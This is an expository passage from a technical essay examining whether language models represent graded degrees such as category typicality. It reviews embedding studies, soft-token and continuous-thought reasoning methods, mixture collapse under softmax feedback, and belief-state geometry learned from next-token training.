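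The paper also tests hidden states, using the prompt "This is a robin." and the layer at which each model's clusters best matched human categories. A layer that separates birds from furniture well may do so partly by making all birds look alike, so it may be poorly suited to showing differences among birds. The paper describes typicality correlations as systematically weaker at these layers than in the input embeddings. But on the set of 552 items, 13 of the 24 left-to-right models with scores for both did slightly better at the chosen layer, though all of them still scored below 0.2.

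It is also unclear which similarity the researchers measured. Their main text describes similarity to the category's name, whereas the captions of the detailed results describe similarity to the centre of the cluster. These can differ a great deal, since the word "bird" has uses that the names of particular birds don't, as in "bird's-eye view". Many items also have several meanings. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) points out that people who judge typicality ignore irrelevant meanings, while a single vector for "crane" includes them all. Shani and colleagues consider this a minor problem in their data, where the median word has two senses.

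Older results show how much the measurement method can matter. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tests whether models find "a robin is a bird" more probable than the same sentence about a less typical bird. A review by Gupta, Haarer and colleagues in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* reports correlations with Rosch's ratings as high as 0.40 for large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2. RoBERTa's input embeddings gave a correlation of only 0.04 with Rosch's 1975 ratings. A correlation of 0.40 is modest, but any information that affects a model's probabilities must be somewhere in the model.

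The study also leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, because it needs access to embeddings. Its results therefore don't cover the most capable systems, though size made little difference among the open models.

### Encoders, decoders and next-token prediction

BERT matches human typicality judgments better than Llama and Gemma do, and Shani and colleagues suggest that a difference in training explains why. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in hidden words. Llama and Gemma are decoders, which read from left to right and learn to predict the next token. This explanation, if correct, would support the case against next-token prediction.

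However, RoBERTa is also an encoder that learns by filling in hidden words, and it scored close to zero, with results like those of GPT-2, the decoder. BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 Medium are similar in size, at about 350 million parameters each. Something that BERT and RoBERTa don't share must therefore help explain BERT's higher scores. One candidate is the tokenizer. BERT's splits an item into 1.65 tokens on average, compared with 2.30 for both of the others, and its vocabulary has less than 16% in common with any other group's.

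The CLIP text model's high scores may instead come from its training, in which it learned to match captions with images. Training on pictures of robins and penguins may help a model represent what birds typically look like. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) finds that models trained with images represent concreteness more clearly than models trained without them, and give ratings closer to people's.

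Word2Vec and GloVe, which did well on all three sets, are older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Word2Vec learns these vectors by predicting words from their neighbours, so prediction itself can't explain the loss of typicality. In both methods, the vector has to contain everything the method has learned about the word, whereas a transformer's layers can add information that its input embedding lacks.

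Shani and colleagues tried to control for training data by comparing encoder and decoder families that could be matched on it. The encoders kept their advantage, but this comparison covered clustering and compression, not typicality. A fair test of the training objective would need to measure typicality at every layer in models matched for size, data and tokenizer.

### Sparse features and moral categories

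If whole vectors mix typicality with other information, splitting them into features might help. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with sparse autoencoders, mainly on Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. They listed the features active for each word and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of features on both divided by the number on either. For most categories, this overlap had a correlation close to zero with human typicality. The clusters matched human categories no better than before.

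This method ignores how strongly each feature activates. Suppose that "robin" activates wings at 0.9, flight at 0.9 and swimming at 0.1, while "penguin" activates wings at 0.6, flight at 0.1 and swimming at 0.9. Both have the same three active features, so their overlap is complete. Bolik and colleagues' result is therefore little evidence about whether strengths follow typicality. It is evidence against the idea that a model represents typicality by which features are active, with each feature covering part of a scale. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often split temperature and similar quantities in this way.

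A second experiment by Bolik and colleagues suggests that lists of active features aren't very stable. A yellow shovel is as much a shovel as any other, so adding "yellow" should leave the features for "shovel" active. In 200 series, the researchers added up to five adjectives to a noun and found that features active for the noun alone often became inactive. Lists that change this easily are a poor place to look for a stable property such as a bird's typicality.

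In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) used a different reference point, the prototype of a moral category. They studied ten categories, such as harm, betrayal and fairness, in 23 open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of each category's most typical actions to get its prototype, then measured how close other actions were to it. If a model grades harm as people do, a killing should be closer to the harm prototype than a slap is.

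At the best layer for each model and category, the correlation with human scores averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. This is well above most of Shani and colleagues' figures, although choosing the best layer after seeing the results raises it somewhat. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict an action's scores in all ten categories. The best model's probe explained 26% of the variation, and the figure reached 34% for care and harm, the easiest pair of categories. The probes could ignore irrelevant parts of the hidden state, which cosine similarity can't do, so this weakness of cosine similarity can't explain their limited success.

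Noise in the human scores might explain some of the mismatch. Rosch averaged ratings from many people, but Li and colleagues used records that each came from a single annotator. If two annotators' scores for the same actions correlated at 0.5, a model that represented the average opinion perfectly would correlate with one annotator's scores at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.37 would then correspond to about 0.52 with the average opinion.

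### Why the results differ

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much closer match in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B several examples of descriptions paired with words, followed by a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the hidden state from which the model predicted the word "moon". The model was trained only to predict next tokens, with no later training on whole answers.

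Xu and colleagues used these hidden states to compute ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the speed or size of animals. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. The correlation was weakest for ratings of clothing by age. The hidden states did better than fixed word embeddings on most of the scales.

The four studies differ in where they looked, how they read off the degree and which human judgments they used:

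| Study | Vectors | How the researchers read the degree | Human judgments | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shani and colleagues | Input embeddings of single words | Similarity to the category | Typicality | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Bolik and colleagues | Sparse features of single words | Overlap of active features | Typicality | Around 0 |
| Li and colleagues | Hidden states for actions | Similarity to an average of typical cases | Moral typicality, one annotator each | 0.37 on average |
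| Xu and colleagues | Hidden states after a description | Ratings computed for one feature at a time | Features such as speed and size | Median 0.82 |

The results differ partly because Xu and colleagues asked an easier question. Speed is one property, whereas typicality combines many properties with different weights. A model could place every bird correctly for size, flight and song and still combine these differently from people. The match was also less close for similarity judgments, which require people to combine properties too. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the hidden states predicted 52% of their choices. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limits the achievable score to about 68%. The largest errors came when people relied on colour or texture.

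Context is another likely reason. Processing "This is a robin." doesn't particularly require the model to work out what kind of bird a robin is, whereas in Xu and colleagues' task it has to identify the concept to predict the word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured the effect of context by placing about 1,000 words in prompts that asked about their category, appearance, typical situations and so on. Each prompt moved the vectors for different words in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation in these movements. A vector from one neutral prompt therefore represents a concept in only one context, and a prompt about birds might reveal typicality that the neutral one does not.

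A well-chosen prompt can draw out these representations, but Xu and colleagues caution that models may not use them when generating ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues found that when GPT-4o-mini is asked to rate typicality, its ratings correlate with English norms at 0.69, but this doesn't show which internal values produce the ratings.

None of these studies changes an internal measure of typicality to see how the model's answers change. People are known to extend a new fact to all birds more readily if they learn it about robins than if they learn it about penguins. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* already tests models for this effect, using made-up facts such as "robins can dax". Researchers could look for a direction in the model's hidden states that orders birds by how typical people judge them to be. They could then move the hidden state for "penguin" along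 it towards "robin", by no more than the natural distance between the two. If the model uses typicality by degrees, larger shifts should make it gradually more likely to conclude from "penguins can dax" that all birds can dax.

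## What is lost when one token is chosen

Even if a model represents the penguin as a poor example of a bird, it must still write a single token next. According to premise 3, choosing that token discards the information about how well the penguin fits the category.

A choice from 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. QwQ-32B, the open reasoning model that *The Illusion of Superposition?* mainly examines, has hidden states of 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one hidden state takes up about 82,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much. Most tokens carry less than the maximum because they are partly predictable. In the toy model, a choice from four words could carry 2 bits, but it carries only 1.4 on average because "fly" has a probability of 0.64.

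These figures would settle the matter if the token were the only thing that reached the next step.

### What later steps can still read

Choosing a token does not permanently destroy the information the model computed before the choice. When the program adds "fly" after "birds", the word "birds" and the model's parameters stay the same, so the model can always recompute the same hidden state and the same probability of 0.24 for "sing".

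The program doesn't need to repeat the calculation, because it keeps part of the result. At every position, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state, and the program stores both. At a later position, the layer computes a query vector and takes its dot product with each stored key. Softmax turns the dot products into weights, and the layer computes the weighted sum of the values. Values can vary as finely as hidden states do. If the value at "penguin" includes a typicality of 0.3, a later position can read that 0.3 whatever token the program picked in between.

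Training encourages models to store such information. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) points out that each hidden state both helps predict the next token and supplies keys and values to every later position. Training on the prediction error at a later token therefore also adjusts how the model computes earlier hidden states. If the typicality of penguins helps predict a word ten tokens later, training can teach the model to store it at "penguin", even though the next token is "is".

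Storing information for later tokens and predicting the next one compete for a model's capacity. Monea and colleagues trained models that take two steps per token. One step stores keys and values permanently, and the other makes the prediction and leaves keys and values that last for only 64 tokens. With 1.7 billion parameters, the loss was 2.390, compared with 2.458 for a standard transformer and 2.411 for a version that kept both sets permanently. A model therefore seems to lose little by forgetting how it arrived at an old prediction, as long as it keeps a separate record of the text. The experiment didn't test whether later positions look up the tokens that weren't chosen, so the evidence that they do is only that the architecture allows it.

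### Results that cannot go back down

Part of premise 3 is true because attention in each layer reads only the keys and values that the same layer computed at earlier positions. In the toy model, the vector at "birds" starts as (1.2, 0.3), becomes (1.7, 0.5) after the lower layer and (2.0, 1.0) after the upper layer. When the model processes "fly", the lower layer can read what it computed from (1.2, 0.3), and the upper layer can read what it computed from (1.7, 0.5). No layer can read (2.0, 1.0), which went only to the output matrix.

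In a model with 60 layers, a result that first appears after layer 50 is available to only the last ten layers at later positions. If the model needs the result for a calculation that takes more than ten layers, it must either work it out again or put it into a token, which passes through all 60. No choice of parameters removes this limit, because lower layers cannot take input directly from higher ones.

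The model loses depth, meaning the number of calculations that can build on one another. Chosen tokens can restore depth, and although they carry little information, they can easily express a judgment of typicality. Once a model has written "penguins are not very typical birds", it can use that judgment from the lowest layer onwards. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, attribute this partly to the extra depth.

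### Soft tokens as a test

If choosing one token throws away something valuable, a model that skips the choice should do better. Soft tokens make it possible to check this, because the program feeds back the whole mixture of embeddings:

ẽ = Σₖ pₖeₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of token k and eₖ is its embedding. Suppose the program keeps the two most likely words from the toy example, "fly" and "sing", and rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. If their embeddings are (0.2, 1.0) and (1.0, −0.4), the soft token is (0.42, 0.62), about a quarter of the way from "fly" to "sing". Different proportions would give a different point on the same line, so the input preserves the proportions.

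Soft Thinking, a method from Zhang and colleagues that requires no training, uses soft tokens while a model reasons and ordinary tokens for the final answer. It is justified as an approximation to the exact probability of an answer, which is a weighted average over every chain of thought the model might write. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 after "fly" and 0.1 after "sing", the average is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68. Soft Thinking instead averages the inputs and runs the model once. That gives 0.68 only if the model's answer changes in proportion to its input. A model that responds to the mixture as it would to "fly" alone gives 0.9.

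Zhang and colleagues report gains for three open models. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, QwQ-32B's average rose from 83.84% to 86.32%, and its correct solutions were 11.6% shorter. The other two models gained 1.71 and 1.11 points, and gains on coding benchmarks were between 0.48 and 0.90 points.

These gains are less impressive than they look. QwQ-32B's largest improvement was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, where Soft Thinking scored 83.33%, or 25 problems. Ordinary sampling averaged 76.88%, but greedy decoding scored 80%, one problem fewer than Soft Thinking. Zhang and colleagues also report results for the best-performing settings of a rule that ends the reasoning once the model has been confident for many steps in a row. Without this rule, Soft Thinking scored 73.33%, below both ordinary methods. They added the rule because models tended to start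 repeating themselves when given soft tokens, which were not part of their training.

### Models follow the most likely token

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, ran Soft Thinking on eight benchmarks and found that it did worse than ordinary sampling. They don't describe a stopping rule like Zhang and colleagues', which may account for some of the disagreement. The averages were:

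| Model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Soft tokens | Soft tokens with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 | 83.41 |

To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. They ran the model three times at each step, once with the soft token, once with only its most likely component, and once with only the second most likely. The predictions from the soft token were usually almost identical to those from the most likely component, and often had almost nothing in common with those from the second.

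A soft token that is 99% one word would produce this result even in a model that preserved the proportions. Wu and colleagues therefore also picked steps where the two leading tokens led to quite different predictions, and fixed the mixture at 0.6 and 0.4. They then applied the output matrix to the hidden states at intermediate layers to see which words were most likely at each layer. Words from both continuations became more likely over the first two or three layers. After that, the model treated the fairly even mixture as a single word. Words associated with the 0.6 token dominated, and those associated with the 0.4 token became less likely, apart from words shared by both.

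This second experiment matters because real soft tokens rarely weight their components evenly. *The Illusion of Superposition?* reports that QwQ-32B's mixtures have an average entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 0.18 nats, about as much as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. Replacing a soft token with its top component gave hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the originals, but the two inputs were often nearly the same. Where the mixtures were more even, the alternatives were often prepositions or punctuation marks, and a mixture of "(" and "{" has little to do with any concept.

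If a chain of soft tokens preserved several lines of reasoning, sampling answers from it repeatedly should produce different solutions. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, tested this with a small GPT-2 model on school mathematics problems. With ordinary chains of thought, the model solved 47.5% of problems in one attempt and 89.5% in at least one of 512 attempts. With soft tokens, the figures were 48.4% and 48.5%, so the extra attempts added almost nothing.

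### Mixing tokens after sampling them

Wu and colleagues found that soft tokens can beat ordinary sampling by a small margin (last column of their table). For those runs, they added random noise to the log-probabilities before mixing, so a less likely token sometimes dominated. Because the mixture no longer had the model's own proportions, the improvement is poor evidence that preserving those proportions helps.

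*Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses chance more directly. At each reasoning step, the program draws three tokens independently and combines their embeddings into one input. When the model assigns most of the probability to one token, all three draws are usually the same and the input is that token's ordinary embedding. When the probability is spread over several tokens, the input mixes two or three of them. Because each draw has a known probability, developers can also train the model by rewarding complete chains of reasoning that end in the right answer.

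With this training, the method had the highest score in 11 of 12 comparisons, covering two sizes of model and six mathematics benchmarks. These are the averages for the 7-billion-parameter model, which could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer except where the table gives another limit:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary tokens | 35.8 |
| Ordinary tokens, limit of 5,120 | 39.6 |
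| Ordinary tokens, with reward training | 37.7 |
| Soft tokens with noise | 40.3 |
| Multiplex Thinking, no extra training | 40.5 |
| Multiplex Thinking, with reward training | 41.6 |

Multiplex Thinking is the best evidence that something useful is lost when a model commits to one token. It beats ordinary tokens by nearly four points when both get the same training. But when neither method is trained, the gap is 4.7 points, and allowing ordinary answers to be a quarter longer recovers 3.8 of them. Multiplex Thinking writes shorter answers, so much of its benefit could come from fitting more reasoning under the length limit.

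The benefit also seems to depend on rough rather than precise proportions between the mixed tokens. The version in the table weights the drawn tokens by the model's own probabilities. Tang and colleagues also tried a plain average of the three draws, which can mix two tokens only in a one-to-two ratio, and it did about equally well. A plain average still roughly reflects the probabilities, because a likely token tends to be drawn more than once. When Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the top five tokens with equal weights, QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell to 6.66%.

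### Feeding the hidden state back

Soft tokens preserve the alternatives but still represent everything in terms of the vocabulary. In Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", Hao and colleagues instead use the final hidden state, which no layer can normally read, directly as the next input. The top layer's output then goes back into the bottom layer, which removes the limit on depth.

A model has to learn to use such inputs. Training starts with written chains of thought, then replaces their steps, beginning with the first, with hidden states that the model feeds back to itself. Hao and colleagues call these continuous thoughts. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a continuous thought only has to help the model predict what follows and need not encode the sentence it replaced.

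Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8k, a set of school math problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with made-up words. A typical puzzle states that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket, then asks whether Rex, who is a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. For the controls, they used the same staged training but either removed the continuous thoughts or replaced them with a fixed "pause" token.

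| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Staged training, no thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Staged training, pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |

On ProsQA, Coconut beats written reasoning by a wide margin but barely beats the controls, so the staged training must account for most of its lead. On GSM8k, continuous thoughts score ten points higher than pause tokens. Pause tokens give the model extra positions to compute at but never return a top-layer result to the bottom, so we would expect this gap if depth matters. Written reasoning still did best on GSM8k, even though each of its steps had to pass through single tokens.

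Hao and colleagues also looked for alternatives inside the thoughts by making the model switch to words partway through. In one puzzle, the most probable next step after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts, the model assigned a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", one of the other options. Greedy decoding would have chosen "lempus" and lost the route to "rorpus".

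### A proof that thoughts can search in parallel

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer can in principle explore many routes this way. "Superposition" here means that one vector holds several search paths, not several features. The transformer's task is to decide which of two points can be reached from a starting point in a network of one-way links.

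Suppose A links to B and C, B links to D, and C links to E. The question is whether A leads to E or to F. A model writing one token at a time has to pick B or C. If it picks B, it ends up at D and has to backtrack. In the proof, a continuous thought is instead the sum of the embeddings of all the points reached so far, scaled to length 1:

- at the start: A
- after one thought: (A + B + C)/√3
- after two thoughts: (A + B + C + D + E)/√5

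Two layers are enough to get from one line to the next. The lower layer labels each link in the prompt with its two ends. The upper layer attends to every link whose starting point is already in the sum and adds the points those links lead to. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the sum with each of the two candidates. The result is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for E and zero for F, so the model answers E.

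The number of thoughts needed is at most the network's diameter, which is the most links on any shortest route between two points. For a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and writes ordinary tokens, the best known method takes a number of steps proportional to n², where n is the number of points. Nobody has proved that ordinary tokens can't do better, so this gap between known methods doesn't yet establish a structural limit on discrete tokens.

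In the proof, the network removes any point whose weight is below a threshold after each step and makes the remaining weights equal, so the thought is a set of points with no gradations among them. But when Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a version of ProsQA, it learned a weighted search, which the proof didn't require. At the second step, its attention averaged 0.03 for links it could not yet reach, 0.71 for reachable links and 1.72 for those on the best route. The model solved nearly every puzzle, while a twelve-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%.

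### What trained models do with continuous thoughts

*The Illusion of Superposition?* retrained GPT-2 and three other language models with the Coconut method, then removed their continuous thoughts to test whether the models needed them. GPT-2 solved 99.0% of ProsQA puzzles both with and without the thoughts, and the largest drop in any of the four models was one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the hidden states at the first thought. These models had learned to get the answer directly from the question and keep it through the later thoughts.

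Models that learned the task from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them. Its hidden states assigned the highest probability to the correct next point but left substantial probability on other neighbouring points, as one would expect from a weighted search. The drop probably exaggerates how much information the thoughts carried. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so removing the thoughts evidently disrupted the model in other ways too.

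The size of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, those with two layers and 768 numbers per vector averaged 96.0%, while those with twelve layers and 320 numbers per vector averaged 72.4%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' proof, in which every token's embedding is at right angles to all the others, so the vectors need more numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. The puzzles used a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. A model like QwQ-32B has 5,120 numbers per vector but a vocabulary far larger than that, so its mixtures would be harder to separate.

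### Architecture or training

Wu and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture and next-token training both make models follow one token. *The Illusion of Superposition?* attributes this more to training. It tested Pythia-1B on equal mixtures of random tokens and found that, in the last layers, the model's predictions became sharply concentrated, while those of a copy with random parameters stayed spread out. The concentration grew steadily during training. However, this measure can't distinguish a model that has dropped all but one component from one that has only learned to make confident predictions.

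Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, used a more direct measure. The test had 1,000 questions, such as whether something is hot or cold, in which a mixture of two words, such as "lava" and "fridge", replaced the name of the thing. Backour measured how far the mixture's hidden state was along the line from the hidden state for "fridge" to the one for "lava". If a mixture that is 70% lava ends up 98% of the way to "lava", the model has lost most of the proportion. The score is 1 if the model preserved every proportion and 0 if it switched abruptly from one word to the other at the halfway mark.

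| Model | Trained | Random parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

The random versions have the same architecture, so their moderate losses come from the architecture alone. Training adds much larger losses, especially in large models. In another of Backour's tests, models received a mixture of half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky" (or similar trios) and had to name its colour. On average, they gave "red" 99.5% of the probability.

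Predicting single tokens may not be the cause. The models had also never been trained on mixed inputs, so nothing had taught them what such inputs mean. *The Illusion of Superposition?* trained some small models on written reasoning before switching them to continuous thoughts, and their hidden states still spread probability over several points. A model can therefore have some training on single tokens and still keep alternatives open. But those models were tiny, and the retrained GPT-2, which had learned from far more text, used its shortcut instead.

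Backour also identifies a cause that better training of the network's layers wouldn't remove. Suppose the layers preserved every mixture perfectly. The program would still turn scores into probabilities with softmax and feed those back as the next mixture. Take two tokens, A and B, each of which makes its own continuation more likely, and let w be the weight on A's side. With u = 2w − 1, which is zero for an even mixture, and equally strong preferences on the two sides, each step gives

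u_next = tanh(Lu/2)

where L is the logarithm of the odds by which each token favours its own continuation. The behaviour changes at L = 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. At L = 4, a weight of 0.60 grows to 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97 in four steps. At L = 1, it shrinks towards an even split, to 0.55, 0.52 and 0.51, and so does every other starting weight. Either way, the original proportion is soon gone. In the two models that Backour measured, L was mostly above 2, so the majority token would take over.

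Coconut avoids this loop because it never converts the hidden state into probabilities, but it has a different weakness. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) describes mathematically how next-token training constrains only the parts of a hidden state that affect the output. A model can therefore predict tokens perfectly while errors build up elsewhere in the vector. After eight steps of feeding the hidden state back, the expected squared error can be eight times what it was after one.

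The loop and the collapse of mixtures are problems for soft tokens, not for ordinary generation. A model doesn't need to represent a lukewarm bath as a mixture of "lava" and "fridge", because "lukewarm" has its own embedding. Similarly, a model can store how typical a penguin is as a bird in the values at "penguin" for later positions to read, or write "an unusual bird" if the lower layers need that information.

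## Whether the training objective teaches degrees

A model can keep a degree for later use only if it has learned to compute one. According to Premise 4, training does not teach it to, because the text supplies only one correct token at each position. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, give the example of a sticker that "can be placed" somewhere. "Put" and "attached" would mean nearly the same thing, but when the training text has "placed", training treats both as wrong.

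The cross-entropy loss is the average over all positions of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. If that token is "placed", moving probability from "put" to "placed" lowers the loss, so synonyms compete for probability in any single example.

### Many single targets

Suppose the context "this sticker can be" occurs 100 times in the training text, and the next word is "placed" 40 times, "put" 35 times and "attached" 25 times. If the model gives these words the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average loss in this context is

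−(0.40 log p₁ + 0.35 log p₂ + 0.25 log p₃)

The loss is lowest, at 1.081, when the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that gave 0.98 to "placed" and 0.01 to each of the others would have a loss of 2.77.

When the next word in the text is "placed", training raises the model's score for "placed" in proportion to 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the probability the model gives that word. When the next word is different, training lowers the score in proportion to p₁. The score settles where the increases and decreases balance. If "placed" comes next in 40 of 100 examples, this happens at p₁ = 0.40, where 40 increases of 0.60 and 60 decreases of 0.40 both total 24. Training on single words therefore teaches graded predictions, even though no single example contains a degree.

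Getting the degrees exactly right lowers the loss only slightly, however. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.099, only 0.018 above the minimum. Training strongly penalizes a model for putting all its probability on one word, but only weakly penalizes it for not learning that "placed" is slightly more common than "put".

Rare contexts weaken the argument further. The context is the whole preceding text, so after a few dozen words almost every context is unique. If a context occurs five times, there is a 24% chance that "attached" never follows it. If it occurs once, the loss for that context is lowest when the model gives a probability of 1 to whichever word came next, which matches the prediction in premise 4.

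A model can still learn the right proportions by treating similar contexts alike. A hundred different sentences about stickers and decals, each seen once, then provide the same evidence as one sentence seen a hundred times. But the loss doesn't specify which contexts are similar. If the model groups stickers with chairs, which people place but seldom attach, it will learn an average that is wrong for both.

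### Which contexts a model groups together

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) gives a mathematical account of this grouping. It splits a trained model's table of scores into two parts. The dominant part depends only on which words ever follow a context in the training text. The second part is sparse and adjusts the scores to match how often each word follows.

As training goes on, contexts that precede similar sets of words get increasingly similar vectors, regardless of how often each word follows. Suppose "placed", "put" and "attached" follow one context 40, 35 and 25 times in 100, and another context 10, 10 and 80 times. The account predicts that the two vectors will still align. The model learns the different frequencies, but they affect the overall geometry less than the set of words does. This may be one reason why comparing whole vectors, as Shani and colleagues did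 for typicality, shows so little evidence of degrees.

Yes-or-no facts about which words follow which contexts can produce degrees of their own, though. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, start from a table that records only whether each word ever follows each context. They show that the concepts a model learns correspond to the table's principal components, the independent patterns that account for most of its variation. A very small table shows how this works:

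| Context | "flew" follows | "swam" follows | Position on the main component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robin | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| The duck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The trout | 0 | 1 | −0.71 |

Subtracting each row's average from its entries reveals the component. The robin's row becomes (0.5, −0.5), the duck's (0, 0) and the trout's (−0.5, 0.5). All three lie on a line from flying to swimming, with the duck halfway along. Rosch and Mervis obtained graded typicality in a similar way, by adding up attributes that each item either had or lacked. A model trained on such text could therefore place the duck between the robin and the trout even if the text contained no numbers.

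### Keeping track of what can't be seen

Good predictions can also require a model to represent degrees internally. Many texts depend on something unstated, such as the writer's mood or the answer to a riddle, which a reader has to infer from the words so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial texts whose hidden cause they knew exactly.

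One example sequence repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1, and a digit that is 0 or 1 at random. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which stage comes next. The belief state is the set of probabilities the reader should give to the three stages. At first each is 1/3. If the first digit is 0, it was either the fixed 0 or a random 0. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the next stage is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3.

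| Digits so far | Next stage is the fixed 0 | Next stage is the fixed 1 | Next stage is random | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows have the same probabilities for the next digit but different ones for the digit after it. That second digit is certain to be 0 after "0, 1", but is 0 only a quarter of the time after "1, 0". A model that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference.

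Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on texts from processes like this one, where the ideal beliefs are points in a triangle or a similar shape. In one case the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A linear probe on hidden states of 64 numbers recovered this fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so they no longer matched the texts, the probe put every point near the centre.

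A second process tested whether the model represents more than the next token. The process produces two random digits, then a third that depends on whether the first two match. Many of its 36 belief states predict the same next digit. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations of them, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. The probe had to combine several layers to find these beliefs, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions that don't affect the next token.

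These models learned degrees from single correct tokens, which premise 4 rules out. But these are degrees of belief, not of typicality.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a transformer will form belief states, because it can look back at earlier tokens and could in principle work everything out afresh at each step. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the text so far that predicts the entire future as well as the full text does. It adds a second training objective, predicting the model's own next hidden state, to encourage such summaries. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks.

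### From artificial digits to language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, including 30 they designed for the study. The models had to infer each process from the sequence itself, and their predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle.

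At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief state, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs explained almost none. Some of this accuracy may come from using thousands of numbers to fit a simple target. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the previous one. But for two of the four families of processes, the hidden states held more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities could provide.

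The models also used this part of the hidden state. When Balcells and colleagues changed it to encode a different belief over the last ten letters, the predictions shifted towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. However, the output was less precise than the hidden states. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as well as a rule based on the last four or so letters.

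In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used training text closer to English than strings of F, Q and V. Jerpelea had one model write about 100 million tokens while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions at a time. The active direction changed about every twenty tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone and compared its hidden states with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew how the text had been made.

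A probe explained 49% of the variation in the ideal beliefs, compared with 41% on the same documents for a model trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the result therefore came from information about how each direction affects word choice, and a smaller part from information about which direction tends to follow which. The two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change, where the order of directions doesn't help.

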